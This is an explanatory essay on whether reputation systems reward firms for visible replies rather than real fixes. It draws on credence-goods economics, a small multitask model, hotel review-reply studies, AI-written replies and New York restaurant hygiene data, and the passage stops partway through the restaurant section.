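# Do Reputation Systems Reward Firms for Visible Responsiveness Rather Than Substantive Fixes?

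## Replies, repairs and what the public can see

A reputation system collects and publishes judgements of a firm so that others can act on them. Examples include star ratings, customer reviews, hygiene grades, safety scorecards and download charts. Firms can respond to the pressure these systems create in more than one way. Suppose guests at two hotels complain online about mould in the bathroom. The first hotel's manager replies within a day, thanking the guest, apologising and promising to look into it. The second hotel's manager doesn't reply but has a plumber mend a leaking pipe behind the tiles. A week later, someone choosing between the hotels from their reviews can see the first manager's reply but not the second manager's repair, even though the first hotel still has mould and the second now has a dry wall.

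The first manager has made a visible response, which is anything a firm does in answer to criticism that the public can see, such as a reply, an apology, a pledge, a rollback or a new setting. The second has made a substantive fix, a change that makes the fault rarer or less severe, whether or not anyone sees it. One act can be both, as when withdrawing a faulty product removes the fault. But if readers give credit for the reply and cannot see the pipe, a hotel that wants good ratings at the lowest cost will spend its money on replies. AI developers now face the same choice. Users, journalists and outside graders judge them in public, and a developer can answer with a blog post, a change to its model, or both.

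A reply can still be valuable in itself. A refund covers part of the guest's loss. A manager who writes that the mould was in one wing, and that the wing is closed until May, gives the next guest information to act on, and most people would rather have an answer than none. The value of the words alone is less certain. Halperin, Ho and colleagues, in *Toward an Understanding of the Economics of Apologies*, ran a field experiment on 1.5 million Uber customers whose cars had come late. Some apologies backfired, and the most effective one came with a coupon for a future trip. The coupon compensated customers but did nothing to make their next car arrive on time.

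### What customers can judge

Whether the public can tell a reply from a repair depends on the kind of fault. In 1970 the economist Phillip Nelson distinguished search goods, such as clothes, which a buyer can inspect before paying, from experience goods, such as wine, which a buyer can judge only after using them. Darby and Karni added credence goods in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (1973). These are goods that a buyer cannot judge with confidence even after using them.

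Car repair is the standard example. *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006) begins with the common advice to ask the mechanic to put the replaced part in the boot of your car. A driver whose car runs again knows that the problem is gone, but not whether the engine needed a new part or only a small adjustment, or whether the mechanic fitted the part on the bill. The old part shows that the mechanic did replace it, and a driver who can judge the damage can also tell whether the replacement was needed.

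The same categories apply to the separate features of a single product. A hotel's location is a search quality. Room noise is an experience quality, which customers can judge after using the product. Kitchen sanitation is a credence quality, which customers cannot judge even after use, because a guest who falls ill can rarely tell which meal was responsible. Mould can involve both experience and credence qualities, since guests can see black spots on the grout but not the damp behind the tiles. A coat of paint covers the spots without fixing the damp.

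Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter (2011), in *The Economics of Credence Goods*, point out that economists use the word "credence" in two senses. In the first, buyers do not know what they need but do notice how well what they bought worked, as with a car repair. In the second, they know what they want but cannot find out whether they got it, as with organic food, tuna caught without harm to dolphins, or electricity from a low-emission plant. Kitchen sanitation fits the second sense, as does the way an AI model behaves when nobody is checking.

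Dulleck and colleagues also tested how far reputation can keep sellers honest in such markets. In their laboratory experiment, 936 participants played sellers and customers. Each seller learned whether a customer needed a cheap or an expensive treatment, and could supply too little, supply too much, or charge for something the customer never received. The experimenters varied four conditions: whether sellers had to supply a sufficient treatment (liability), whether customers could check what they had received (verifiability), whether customers could recognise sellers from earlier dealings (reputation), and whether customers could choose among sellers (competition). Liability had a crucial effect on efficiency, while reputation had little effect. Competition lowered prices and maximised trade, but without liability many sellers still supplied too little.

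Reputation was limited in that experiment because customers could remember a seller but could not learn how the seller had treated anyone else. Public ratings pool the experience of thousands of customers, but pooling helps only when each customer has some of the evidence. A mother knows whether she had complications in childbirth but not whether her hospital's complication rate is high, which can be calculated by combining all the mothers' records. Pooling reviews from a thousand diners reveals no more about a restaurant's kitchen than a single review does if none of the diners has been inside it.

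### Pressure and information

Feedback can improve a firm by telling it what is wrong or by giving it an incentive to act. Reviews can "inform and incentivize" low-rated firms, as *I Hear You* (Ananthakrishnan, Proserpio and Sharma, 2023) puts it. Feedback that only needs to inform the firm can be private, such as a phone call. The incentive comes from fear of losing customers or reputation, so it requires feedback that is public or that the firm expects to become public. Further reviews about mould don't inform a manager who already knows about it. Reviews may also teach a manager a great deal without giving them much reason to act, for example if the firm has no rivals within fifty miles.

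*Call Me Maybe* (Kaul, Anderson and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect of asking customers for feedback at 274 small firms in Rwanda. Most had no website, so customers could not read one another's complaints. For a year, a randomly chosen group of firms privately asked either 30% or 70% of their customers for their opinions. These firms were 118.4% more likely than the control firms to make the kinds of changes that customers' comments called for, and they ended with 62.0% higher monthly revenue and 54.5% higher profit. Customers they hadn't asked still spent 77.4% more than the control firms' customers, which points to real changes in the business. Customers they had asked spent a further 27.0% more, so asking had some effect of its own. These firms had rarely sought customers' opinions before, so they had more to learn than a hotel chain that already receives plenty of feedback. Even so,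 asking 70% of customers brought little more benefit than asking 30%.

Hibbard, Stockard and Tusler (2003) compared public and private reporting on Wisconsin hospitals in *Does Publicizing Hospital Performance Stimulate Quality Improvement Efforts?* In the autumn of 2001, a purchasing cooperative of employers published *QualityCounts*, which rated twenty-four hospitals on deaths and complications, and had it inserted in the Madison newspaper. The researchers randomly assigned the state's other general hospitals to receive either a private report on their own performance or no report. About nine months later, they asked the hospitals which of seven improvement activities in obstetrics they had under way. Hospitals in the public report averaged 3.4 activities, compared with 2.5 for those that received a private report and 2.0 for those that received none.

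The activities that hospitals list measure effort, and hospitals in a public report have a motive to list many. Hibbard, Stockard and Tusler (2005) found in *Hospital Performance Reports* that, two years after the report, only one of the eight public-report hospitals that had started with worse-than-expected obstetric scores still had such a score. Two-thirds of similar hospitals with a private report had not improved, and the share was almost as high among those without a report. More activities also went with better outcomes in the public-report group, where hospitals whose ratings rose had averaged 5.7 activities and those whose ratings did not change had averaged 2.6.

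Hibbard and colleagues examined 2,234 hospital discharges and found that patients did not shift towards the better-rated hospitals or away from the worse ones. Hospital managers had expected the report to affect their public image but not their market share. Concern for reputation seems to have motivated the hospitals, rather than the loss of customers that the textbook account emphasises.

The public group was not random, because it consisted of the hospitals the cooperative had chosen to rate, and eight hospitals is a small sample. A second analysis, which adjusted for hospital size, found that hospitals given private reports had also improved more than those given none, and that the public and private groups did not differ. The difference returned only when the researchers left out one large hospital whose rating had fallen. Information alone may therefore account for much of the gain.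 But the report certainly presented complication rates, which no patient could judge, in a form that neighbours and colleagues could read at a glance.

### A model of fixing and replying

When the public can see one kind of work and not another, pressure can pull effort to the wrong place. Economists call this the multitasking problem. When only some of a firm's or worker's tasks earn a reward, effort moves to those tasks. The classic treatment is Holmstrom and Milgrom's *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991), whose leading example is a teacher whose pay depends on pupils' test scores. The tests measure basic skills but not curiosity or independent thinking. A bigger bonus for test scores takes time away from untested teaching if the two kinds of teaching compete for the same hours, but it helps both if one makes the other easier. In another example, a homeowner cannot measure a builder's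 care and attention to detail. Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that the efficient contract then pays a fixed sum, with no bonus even for things the homeowner can measure, such as finishing on time.

A homeowner can decide not to offer a bonus, but nobody decides how strongly a hotel's ratings will affect its bookings, so the pressure has to be taken as given. A small model, adapted from Holmstrom and Milgrom's, shows what a firm does under that pressure. It keeps the competition between tasks but leaves out risk and noisy measurement. Its numbers are illustrative and not based on data.

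The firm chooses how much effort to put into fixing, f, and how much into replying, r, so as to maximise

w(s·f + r) − f²/2 − r²/2 − k·f·r

Here w is the weight of reputation, or how much the firm gains from each unit of public credit. Customers see replies in full but only a share s of a fix, between 0 and 1. The squared terms are costs, and they make each additional hour on a task cost more than the last. The number k, between −1 and 1, measures how much the two efforts crowd each other out. It is positive when they draw on the same staff and budget, and negative when one makes the other cheaper.

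The firm adds to each kind of effort until the next unit costs as much as it earns. For fixing, this gives f = w·s − k·r, and for replying, r = w − k·f. Putting the second equation into the first gives

f = w(s − k)/(1 − k²), with r = w − k·f

When s is less than or equal to k, the formula gives zero or a negative number. Effort cannot be negative, so the firm does no fixing. A firm that only replies sets r equal to w. Its first unit of fixing would earn w·s in credit and add k·w to the cost of replying, so that unit is worthwhile only if s is greater than k.

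| What customers see and how the tasks interact | w | s | k | Fixing f | Replying r |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The whole fix; tasks compete | 10 | 1 | 0.5 | 6.67 | 6.67 |
| Most of the fix; tasks compete | 10 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 1.33 | 9.33 |
| Less than half of the fix; tasks compete | 10 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0 | 10 |
| The same, with twice the pressure | 20 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0 | 20 |
| Less than half of the fix; replying helps fixing | 10 | 0.4 | −0.5 | 12 | 16 |

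When customers see the whole fix, fixing effort f is 10 × (1 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.25), or 6.67, and the firm splits its effort evenly between replies and fixes. When they see 60% of the fix, fixing effort falls by four-fifths, and at 40% it falls to zero. At that point, doubling the weight of reputation, for example because twice as many people read the reviews, doubles the replies but still produces no fixes.

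The last row of the table differs from the third only in the sign of k. Suppose the person who writes the replies has to read the complaints, notices that nine of them concern the same corridor, and tells maintenance. Replying then makes fixing easier, and the hotel does more of both than in any other row where w is 10. Here the information route operates within the incentive route. This effect disappears if the hotel hands its replies to an outside agency that never speaks to maintenance. Then k is about zero, because replying and fixing neither compete with nor help each other. With s at 0.4, the hotel's fixing effort is 4, a third of what it would be if a manager read the complaints.

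Holmstrom and Milgrom also point out that a task can be encouraged either by rewarding it or by reducing the reward for whatever competes with it. If readers gave no credit for replies, the hotel in the third row would stop writing them and put an effort of 4 into fixing problems.

So far, the model gives the hotel no reason to fix anything except the credit. Real managers have other reasons, such as pride in the place or fear of a lawsuit, and Holmstrom and Milgrom also allow for people who do some work without a bonus. If such motives add 2 to the value of each unit of fixing, with s still 0.4 and k still 0.5, a hotel under no public pressure puts an effort of 2 into fixing. Very light pressure raises that to at most 2.5. As pressure increases further, the effort falls to 1.33 when w is 10 and to zero when w is 20. Heavy public pressure can therefore stop a hotel from making repairs it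 would have made with no pressure at all. Legal liability adds to the private motive and does not depend on what customers notice, which fits its strong effect in the experiment by Dulleck and colleagues.

More public pressure therefore brings more repair only if customers can see enough of the fix or if replying helps the firm fix problems. Both conditions can change. For example, a hotel can post the plumber's invoice, and a restaurant can display its inspection grade on the door so that diners learn something about the kitchen. Posting the invoice or the grade raises s. The model leaves out the possibility that readers learn to discount polite replies when no repair follows.

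### Judging a particular case

When a firm has been publicly criticized, it helps to ask whether the public could see the fault, how the firm responded, and what an independent measure shows. An independent measure is evidence about the fault that the firm's response cannot itself influence, such as an inspection, a crash test or a second review site. The rating that prompted the response is not independent, because an apology may make the next reviewer more lenient even as the fault gets worse.

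A fall in complaints after a firm starts replying to reviews might have happened anyway, so many studies of reputation use difference-in-differences, which compares the change in a treated group with the change over the same period in an untreated one. If mould complaints fell from 8 to 5 per hundred guests at hotels that had begun to reply, and from 8 to 6 at hotels that had not, the estimated effect of replying is a fall of 1 per hundred. This estimate depends on the assumption that both groups would otherwise have changed in parallel. *Channels of Impact* (Chevalier, Dover and Mayzlin, 2017) therefore compares reviews of the same hotel just before and just after it began to reply, on sites that allow replies and on sites that do not.

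## Hotels that reply to reviews on TripAdvisor

TripAdvisor, a travel review site, lets a hotel's manager post a public reply beneath any guest's review. A reply takes a few minutes and may improve the hotel's rating, which is worth money. Lewis and Zervas (2019), in *The Supply and Demand Effects of Review Platforms*, followed hotel prices, sales and reviews in five US states from 2005 to 2014. In 2005, demand for a hotel had no measurable link with its average rating on the main travel sites, but by 2014 the link was substantial. Good hotels tend to have both high ratings and full rooms, so the link alone is weak evidence that ratings influence bookings, but its growth over the decade suggests that they had come to do so.

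### The same hotel on two sites

Proserpio and Zervas (2017), in *Online reputation management*, asked whether replying to reviews raises a hotel's rating and, if so, why. Their difference-in-differences analysis used the same hotels' reviews on Expedia, where managers seldom replied, as the control group.

Proserpio and Zervas collected the complete review history of hotels in Texas, which came to 314,776 TripAdvisor reviews of 5,356 hotels and 519,962 Expedia reviews of 3,845 hotels. Managers had replied to 31.5% of the TripAdvisor reviews and 2.3% of the Expedia reviews. The researchers left out the hotels that replied on Expedia.

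Hotels that began replying gained 0.12 stars on TripAdvisor's five-point scale and received 12% more reviews, while their Expedia ratings did not change. Even a gain that small could raise a hotel's displayed rating by half a star, because TripAdvisor rounded averages to the nearest half star. It displayed an average of 4.24 as 4 and an average of 4.26 as 4.5. Proserpio and Zervas wrote in BusinessDay, a Nigerian newspaper, that about a third of the hotels rose by at least half a displayed star within six months of their first reply, though some of them would presumably have risen anyway.

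Expedia ratings provide an independent measure because guests who book through Expedia stay in the same rooms as guests who review on TripAdvisor. If a manager had fixed a leaking bathroom pipe in the month the replies began, ratings on both sites should have risen. Only people reading TripAdvisor could see the replies, so a rise on TripAdvisor alone suggests that the replies changed the reviews while the rooms stayed much the same.

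The same pattern would appear if managers who start to care about TripAdvisor made improvements that its users particularly value, such as faster Wi-Fi, and Expedia guests didn't mention them. Proserpio and Zervas tested this by comparing guests who stayed at the same hotel at the same time, some of whom posted their reviews before the hotel started replying and some after. Both groups had the same Wi-Fi, but only the later reviewers could see the manager's replies before writing. The later reviewers gave ratings about 0.1 stars higher than the earlier ones, which is nearly the whole of the original effect.

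Proserpio and Zervas think the replies changed who complains. A guest with a minor complaint may stay silent to avoid an awkward exchange after seeing that the manager answers critics in public. This would explain why hotels received fewer but longer negative reviews after they began replying. The drop was sharpest among short negative reviews, which are the easiest for a manager to dispute, while guests with detailed grievances still wrote.

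A small change in who writes reviews is enough to explain the gain. Suppose a hotel has 100 reviews that average 3.9 stars. If four of the guests who gave one star had not posted, the other 96 reviews would average 4.02, a rise of 0.12. Twelve extra five-star reviews would raise the average by almost as much. In both cases, travellers see a better rating although the hotel has not changed. In their summary of an early version of the study, Proserpio and Zervas warned that travellers are unlikely to know that such a site under-reports bad experiences.

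Hotels tended to start replying after their ratings had fallen, and ratings that drop by chance usually recover on their own. The comparison with Expedia corrects for this if ratings fell on both sites. But if a hotel happened to get a run of harsh reviewers only on TripAdvisor, part of the later rise would have happened without the replies.

In *Effects of managerial response on consumer eWOM and hotel performance*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2016) reported a gain about twice as large. Across 1,045 hotels, replying was associated with a rise of 0.235 stars and 17.3% more reviews. But a TripAdvisor rating alone cannot show whether rooms improved or critics became less vocal, so the larger gain is no better evidence of repairs than the smaller one.

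Other changes in who writes reviews have moved ratings by similar amounts. *Ask More, Hear Less* (2026) describes research on hotels that joined a TripAdvisor programme for requesting reviews from guests. Their ratings rose by 0.151 stars and the number of reviews by 34.3%, while the average review became 16.9% shorter. Asking every guest brings in satisfied people who would not otherwise have written a review.

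### When replies attract complaints

Chevalier and colleagues studied the same question and found that ratings fell after hotels began replying. They collected reviews from 2009 to 2014 for 1,843 hotels, ranging from upper mid-range (such as Holiday Inn) to luxury, in fifty mid-sized to large American cities. They compared ratings in the six weeks before and after a hotel's first reply, using the booking sites Priceline and Orbitz as the comparison sites without replies. They also subtracted the average change among other hotels in the same city.

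Among the 1,807 hotels that started replying on TripAdvisor, the number of reviews in six weeks rose by 1.24, from an average of 4.5. The average rating fell by 0.06 stars, and reviews grew by 51 characters from an average of 763. On Expedia, where some of these hotels also replied, ratings fell by 0.07 stars after the first reply. On Hotels.com, which also allowed replies, ratings did not change.

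Chevalier and colleagues argue that replies draw out criticism in particular because they show guests that the manager is listening. Someone who writes about a broken shower can then hope to get it mended as well as to warn other travellers, whereas praise has no such practical purpose. After hotels began replying, ratings fell by 0.14 stars at those whose first replies went to reviews averaging under three stars, but did not fall at those that first answered more favourable reviews. Hotels chose which reviews to answer, so this comparison cannot show that answering critics caused the fall. The published article adds an online experiment to examine the mechanism.

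The two teams therefore disagree about whether replies discourage or encourage complaints. Chevalier and colleagues give two main reasons for this, the first being the choice of comparison site. Hotels could reply on Expedia too, so the Texas hotels that replied only on TripAdvisor had chosen to favour that site and may have favoured its users in other ways. Comparing guests like Alice and Rodrigo removes much of this concern, because both stayed at the hotel before it began replying.

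The second reason is that the Texas study included budget motels, which Chevalier and colleagues left out. In their fifty cities, the excluded classes made up 44% of hotels but only 19% of reviews. This can explain only part of the gap. Chevalier and colleagues found no rise in ratings in any class they studied, so if Texas had a similar mix of hotels, the budget motels would have had to gain more than a quarter of a star on average to produce an overall gain of 0.12 stars.

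The two groups of managers also behaved differently. In Texas they answered between 27% and 33% of reviews at every star level. In the fifty cities they replied more often and at greater length to bad reviews, averaging 703 characters for reviews of three stars or fewer and 516 for better ones. Guests who see a manager thank people for praise learn that the manager reads everything, while those who see only long answers to critics may conclude that criticism gets attention. This explanation would fit both results, though neither team tested it directly. The length of the comparison may also matter, because the first people to write after a manager starts replying could be those who had been waiting for someone to listen.

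Both teams found that ratings barely moved on the sites without replies. Expedia ratings stayed flat in Texas, and average ratings on Priceline and Orbitz hardly changed over Chevalier and colleagues' six-week windows. So whether replies pushed TripAdvisor ratings up or down, the hotels do not seem to have changed much when the replies began. Chevalier and colleagues chose such short windows to exclude longer-run investment in the hotel, so their results cannot rule out slower repairs.

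### Managers who read the complaints

Ananthakrishnan and colleagues, including Proserpio, looked for those slower improvements at American hotels on TripAdvisor and Expedia. They treated replies as a sign that a manager reads the reviews. Ratings rose more at hotels that were more likely to pay attention to reviews. Low-rated hotels gained most, since they had more to put right. The team also used software to analyse the text of reviews and found that attentive hotels improved on the issues their guests mentioned most often.

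In an earlier working paper version of the study, Ananthakrishnan and colleagues found smaller gains at hotels that wrote more canned replies, meaning stock paragraphs that would suit almost any review. A manager who pastes the same thanks under every complaint has probably not read the complaints. Ananthakrishnan, Sharma and Proserpio (2020), in *Does Quality Improve with Customer Voice?*, also found that chain hotels accounted for much of the improvement, probably because each improvement costs a chain less.

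Reviews have helped improve independent hotels too. *Do Online Reviews Improve Product Quality?* (Pazgal, Wang and Chaudhry, 2018) used data covering 89% of US hotels and found that the quality of independent hotels rose more in markets where travellers used review sites more. Unknown independent hotels have more to gain from good reviews because they have no brand to reassure travellers.

Some of Ananthakrishnan and colleagues' evidence would also fit a change in who complains. If replies deter critics, a low-rated hotel would gain more from replying even if it repaired nothing, because it has more critics to deter. Canned replies might deter critics less than personal ones, since they suggest that nobody is checking what guests write, so they would also produce smaller gains. The evidence on topics is harder to explain this way. If replies only deterred complaints, complaints should fall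 on all issues, with no special improvement on those guests had raised most. But topics can also shift for reasons other than repairs. Chevalier and colleagues found that reviews discussed staff and service more often once managers began replying.

Managers may also read reviews without replying to them. A case study of four high-end hotels in the western United States, summarised by 4Hoteliers (2013), found that two replied regularly and two almost never did, but the latter two still monitored complaints and acted on them. A study that uses replies to identify attentive managers would misclassify these two hotels as inattentive. Such errors make the gap between attentive and inattentive hotels look smaller than it is.

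*Making words speak* (Ordanini, Nanni and Srinivasan, 2018) describes a randomised trial in 135 Italian hotels that separated reading reviews from replying to them. Some managers received software that extracted the main points from their reviews and displayed them visually. Managers who used it were more likely to identify their hotel's main weakness and act on it. Service quality at the hotels given the software rose by 5.4% during the trial. The gain was larger where managers were accountable for their actions and smaller at hotels that were already performing well.

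The Italian trial is the best evidence that reviews can lead to repairs, because the researchers randomly chose which managers got the software. The treatment was also private, so guests deciding whether to complain saw no new replies. The argument that replies silence critics therefore does not apply. The larger gains at weaker hotels match what Ananthakrishnan and colleagues found in the United States.

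### Whether both findings can hold

In Texas, the Expedia ratings of hotels that replied to reviews did not rise. This seems to contradict Ananthakrishnan and colleagues' finding that hotels that reply improve, but the studies measured different things.

| | Proserpio and Zervas | Chevalier and colleagues | Ananthakrishnan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| What a reply stands for | Something the next reviewer sees | Something the next reviewer sees | A sign that the manager reads reviews |
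| Hotels | Texas, all classes | Fifty US cities, upper mid-range to luxury | United States |
| Compared with | The same hotel on Expedia | The same hotel on Priceline and Orbitz, and other hotels in the city | Hotels less likely to pay attention to reviews |
| Rating after replies begin | Up 0.12 on TripAdvisor, flat on Expedia | Down 0.06 on TripAdvisor, flat on Priceline and Orbitz | Up more at attentive hotels, most at low-rated ones |

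Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of comparison group. Proserpio and Zervas subtract the change in a hotel's Expedia rating from the change in its TripAdvisor rating. A repaired shower pleases guests on both sites, so its effect cancels out and is not part of the 0.12 stars that remain. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues compare one group of hotels with another, so their estimate includes the effect of repairs.

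The evidence against repairs in Texas is that Expedia ratings stayed flat on average across all the hotels that replied, including good hotels with little to fix and hotels whose managers pasted in stock replies. If a quarter of the hotels improved enough to gain 0.1 stars and the rest did not change, the average would rise by only 0.025 stars. A change that small is very hard to detect. The standard error on Chevalier and colleagues' estimate of the change in TripAdvisor ratings, from 1,210 hotels, was 0.027. The flat ratings therefore rule out large repairs at most hotels, but some hotels may have made real improvements.

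Repairs also take longer than replies. A manager can answer a month of complaints in an afternoon, but new carpets may have to wait for next year's budget. A comparison based mostly on the first few months after a hotel starts replying would barely reflect improvements made a year or more later.

So both findings can be true. Replying changes who writes reviews, whether or not the hotel fixes anything. Some managers who reply also read the reviews and act on them, especially at poor hotels. In the model of fixing and replying, k is negative for a manager who learns from complaints while answering them and about zero for one who pastes in a stock paragraph. Travellers who see only a higher rating on TripAdvisor cannot tell which kind of manager runs the hotel. It would help to check the hotel's rating on a site where it does not reply, and to see whether its replies mention anything specific.

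### Replies written by AI

The second of these checks is becoming less useful. A specific reply used to be some evidence of attention, because someone had to read the review to write it. A language model can now write a reply that mentions a broken shower and the guest's anniversary without the manager seeing the complaint or the answer.

According to Walton College's *Should Businesses Use AI to Respond to Online Reviews?*, which summarises a 2026 article in the *Journal of Public Policy & Marketing*, people generally could not tell AI replies to reviews from human ones unless they knew the source. The replies differed in their language, but not in ways that gave the source away. The researchers used ChatGPT-3.5, an old model, and there is little reason to expect replies from newer models to be easier to spot.

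AI replies can also contain false information. *Align Generative Artificial Intelligence with Human Preferences* (2026) addresses the problem that many reviews go unanswered because human replies take time and money. It trained a language model on past reviews and managers' real replies, and found that the model's replies often included invented facts about the customers, the firms and their dealings with each other. A model can learn from such data how managers write, but it has no information about whether a particular hotel has fixed its pipes. A sentence such as "we have since replaced the tiles" was useful to the next guest because a manager would usually write it only if it was true. A model may write it only because replies about mould typically end that way.

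The most direct evidence on whether AI replies change reviews is a small study by Ali, Kasturiratne and colleagues, who analysed 11,393 reviews of five Indian restaurants in a British tourist city over six months. One restaurant began posting replies written by ChatGPT, and the other four served as controls. The sentiment of the first restaurant's reviews improved significantly compared with the others, by similar amounts on Google and Facebook and on delivery apps such as Deliveroo. Because only one restaurant used ChatGPT, a new chef or a better waiter could have produced the same result. The study also measured the tone of reviews, which replies can change without any improvement in the food.

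Answering every review seems to bring a hotel little benefit, though hotels that can reply for free may be tempted to do it. Anderson and Han (2016), in a report for Cornell University's hospitality research centre, found that the returns to replying levelled off once a hotel answered about 40% of its reviews, and that answering too many was worse than answering none. Liu, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *The saturation effect in hotel managerial response*, analysed more than two million reviews of 4,888 hotels. Replies raised the later ratings of low-rated hotels, but each additional reply helped less than the one before. Both studies date from when most replies still took a manager some effort. If travellers come to assume that software writes the replies, they should value them even less as a sign of attention, and guests should have less of the incentive to report faults that Chevalier and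 colleagues describe.

AI can also help with repairs if the hotel uses it to read reviews. The software in the Italian trial summarised complaints for managers, who then acted on them. A language model can do the same and sort a year of reviews by room and fault. A hotel that uses AI only to write replies learns no more from its reviews than one that hires an outside agency to reply.

About 40% of US travellers used generative AI to plan a trip in 2025, according to industry research cited in *Whose hotel does the AI recommend?* (Baig, Gillani and Ali, 2026). The researchers asked twelve language models to choose between five invented hotels, using 3,024 sets of hotels for each model and varying the hotels' details at random. Raising a hotel's guest rating from 3.9 to 4.7 increased its chance of being chosen by 31.6 percentage points. A certificate from Green Key, an outside body that checks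 hotels' environmental practices, added 11.6 points. A line stating that management responds to guest reviews added 0.1 points, statistically equivalent to zero.

The models saw only that one line, not the replies, and some were older systems such as GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Pro, so current assistants that can read full reviews may behave differently. On this evidence, though, replying helps a hotel with these travellers only if it raises the rating, as it did in Texas with no sign that the rooms had improved.

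## Restaurant hygiene in New York: Yelp reviews and city inspections

The hotel studies had to infer repairs from ratings on a second site because no independent party checked whether hotels had made them. Restaurants allow a more direct test because city inspectors record what they find in the kitchen. Most kitchen hygiene is a credence quality, meaning diners can't judge it even after eating. They notice a cockroach on the wall or lukewarm chicken, but they can't tell whether the cook owns a thermometer. If public pressure fixes only the faults that the public can see, reviews should lead restaurants to get rid of cockroaches but not to buy missing thermometers.

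Farronato and Zervas (2026), in *Consumer Reviews and Regulation*, looked for this pattern in New York City. They matched the health department's record of every violation cited between July 2010 and September 2016 with customer reviews on Yelp and table availability on OpenTable, a booking site. About 61% of the city's roughly 49,000 restaurants were on Yelp and 4.5% were on OpenTable. Inspectors arrive unannounced at least once a year and check for violations under more than 100 codes. The study covers the twenty most common codes, which account for over 80% of the violations cited at first inspections.

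### What reviews reveal about a kitchen

In the full manuscript, *Consumer Reviews and Regulation* (2024), Farronato and Zervas first examined what diners write before an inspector finds a particular violation. For each inspection, they counted the words in reviews from the previous three months. For each of 12,176 word stems, they estimated how much more often it appeared in negative reviews when the inspector then found a given violation. They controlled for the restaurant's cuisine, postcode and chain membership, and for the month. Without those controls, "sushi" would seem to predict badly chilled food, because sushi restaurants keep raw fish and break the rule on chilling food more often.

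These estimates turn a restaurant's recent negative reviews into one score for each violation:

z = φ₁c₁ + φ₂c₂ + φ₃c₃ + …

Here c₁ is the number of times the first word appears, and φ₁ is its weight, or how strongly that word is linked to the violation. Suppose "roach" had a weight of 2 for cockroaches, "filthy" a weight of 1 and "slow" a weight of zero. A review calling a restaurant slow, filthy and full of roaches would score 3.

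Farronato and Zervas next compared two models for predicting each violation. One used only the letter grade in the restaurant's window, and the other added the restaurant's Yelp star rating and the text scores. They trained both on four-fifths of the restaurants and tested them on the rest.

They measured accuracy by the area under the curve, or AUC. For a pair of inspections, one that found cockroaches and one that did not, the AUC is the chance that the prediction gives the higher risk to the restaurant with cockroaches. If inspectors found cockroaches at two restaurants and none at three others, there are six such pairs, and a prediction that orders four correctly has an AUC of 4/6, or 0.67. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1.

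The letter grade alone was barely better than guessing, with an AUC below 0.55 for all but one code. Adding the reviews gave AUCs between 0.51 and 0.68, so even the best prediction misordered about one pair in three. Most of the improvement came from the review text, and little came from the star ratings. The table shows the gain in AUC from adding reviews for eight of the twenty codes, and how often inspectors found each fault, according to the published appendix.

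| Violation | Share of first inspections | Gain in AUC | Some words that became more common beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hot food kept below 140°F (60°C) | 20.5% | 0.13 | poison, sick, nauseous |
| Contaminated food, or food that staff should have thrown away | 11.5% | 0.10 | bouncer, gratuity, incompetent |
| Live cockroaches | 7.8% | 0.08 | roach, filth, filthy |
| No supervisor with a food protection certificate | 9.3% | 0.07 | driver, Groupon, delivery |
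| Cold food kept above 41°F (5°C) | 35.6% | 0.07 | inedible, bland, poison |
| Mice | 25.9% | 0.03 | dimsum, fraud, nickel |
| Badly built or maintained surfaces that do not touch food | 48.2% | 0.02 | incompetent, disrespect, refuse |
| No thermometer for checking food | 7.2% | 0.00 | hostile, unsanitary, sandwich |

Reviews improve predictions most for faults that diners can see or that make them ill. They don't help predict problems with thermometers or pesticide use, and they barely help with the cleanliness of the cooks. They also help little with mice, which inspectors find in a quarter of first inspections but diners rarely see. The fault that inspectors found most often, badly built or maintained surfaces, is among those that reviews predict worst.

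The words match the violations less closely than this pattern suggests. Farronato and Zervas treat the top five codes, including the missing certificate, as "informative". But diners can't see whether the supervisor has a certificate, and words like "driver", "Groupon" and "delivery" have nothing to do with certificates. These words probably mark a kind of restaurant, perhaps a cheap one that relies on takeaway orders, where certificates are more often missing. Similarly, "bouncer" and "gratuity" describe a night out better than they describe contaminated food. The comparison prediction uses only the letter grade, so any clue about the type of restaurant counts as a gain from reviews.

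### Whether diners stay away

Restaurants have a commercial reason to respond to these reviews only if diners respond to them too. Each morning between 2013 and 2016, Farronato and Zervas recorded whether each OpenTable restaurant still had a table for two between 6:30 and 7:30 that evening. They then looked at restaurants that received a review of three stars or fewer whose text ranked in the worst fifth for hygiene, judged by the five informative codes. The average chance of selling out was 19%. It was 0.6 percentage points lower in the fifteen days after such a review than in the fifteen days before, or about one fewer sold-out evening in every 170.

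Any bad review might put diners off, so Farronato and Zervas compared these restaurants with others that received low-star reviews. Reviews with bad hygiene signals led to an additional fall of 0.3 points, so they attribute about half of the total effect to hygiene. The result was the same when they included only restaurants with an A in the window, so diners seem to have learned something from the reviews that they had not learned from the grade.

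Their checks leave some doubt about how specific that information was. With a hygiene signal built only from hot food, contaminated food and cockroaches, the additional fall was 0.14 points, which was not distinguishable from zero. Adding the certificate and cold food raised it to 0.32, and adding the other fifteen codes, including thermometers and pesticides, raised it only to 0.35. If diners were reacting to precise information about hygiene, codes that reviews barely predict should have diluted the effect, so the signal may partly measure how unpleasant the whole visit sounded.

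OpenTable restaurants are also unusual, since 84% are in Manhattan and reviews predict their violations less well than those of other restaurants. The effect on an ordinary neighbourhood restaurant could be larger or smaller.

### Whether kitchens get cleaner

Yelp tends to place recently reviewed restaurants higher in its search results, so Farronato and Zervas counted a restaurant as visible if it had received a review in the 90 days before an inspection. They used difference-in-differences to test whether visible restaurants outperformed less visible ones by more on the five informative violation codes than on the other fifteen.

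In a plain regression, visible restaurants were 0.6 percentage points less likely to break an informative code, relative to the other codes. With the strictest controls, which compare each restaurant with itself on the same code at different times, the gap shrank to 0.2 points and was no longer distinguishable from zero.

Neither number proves that reviews make restaurants cleaner, because reviews and cleanliness can rise together for other reasons. An owner who wants more customers may advertise and scrub the dining room in the same month. A restaurant that cleans up may attract more diners, who then write reviews. To address this, Farronato and Zervas used an instrumental variable, something that changes how many reviews a restaurant gets and affects hygiene only through that change.

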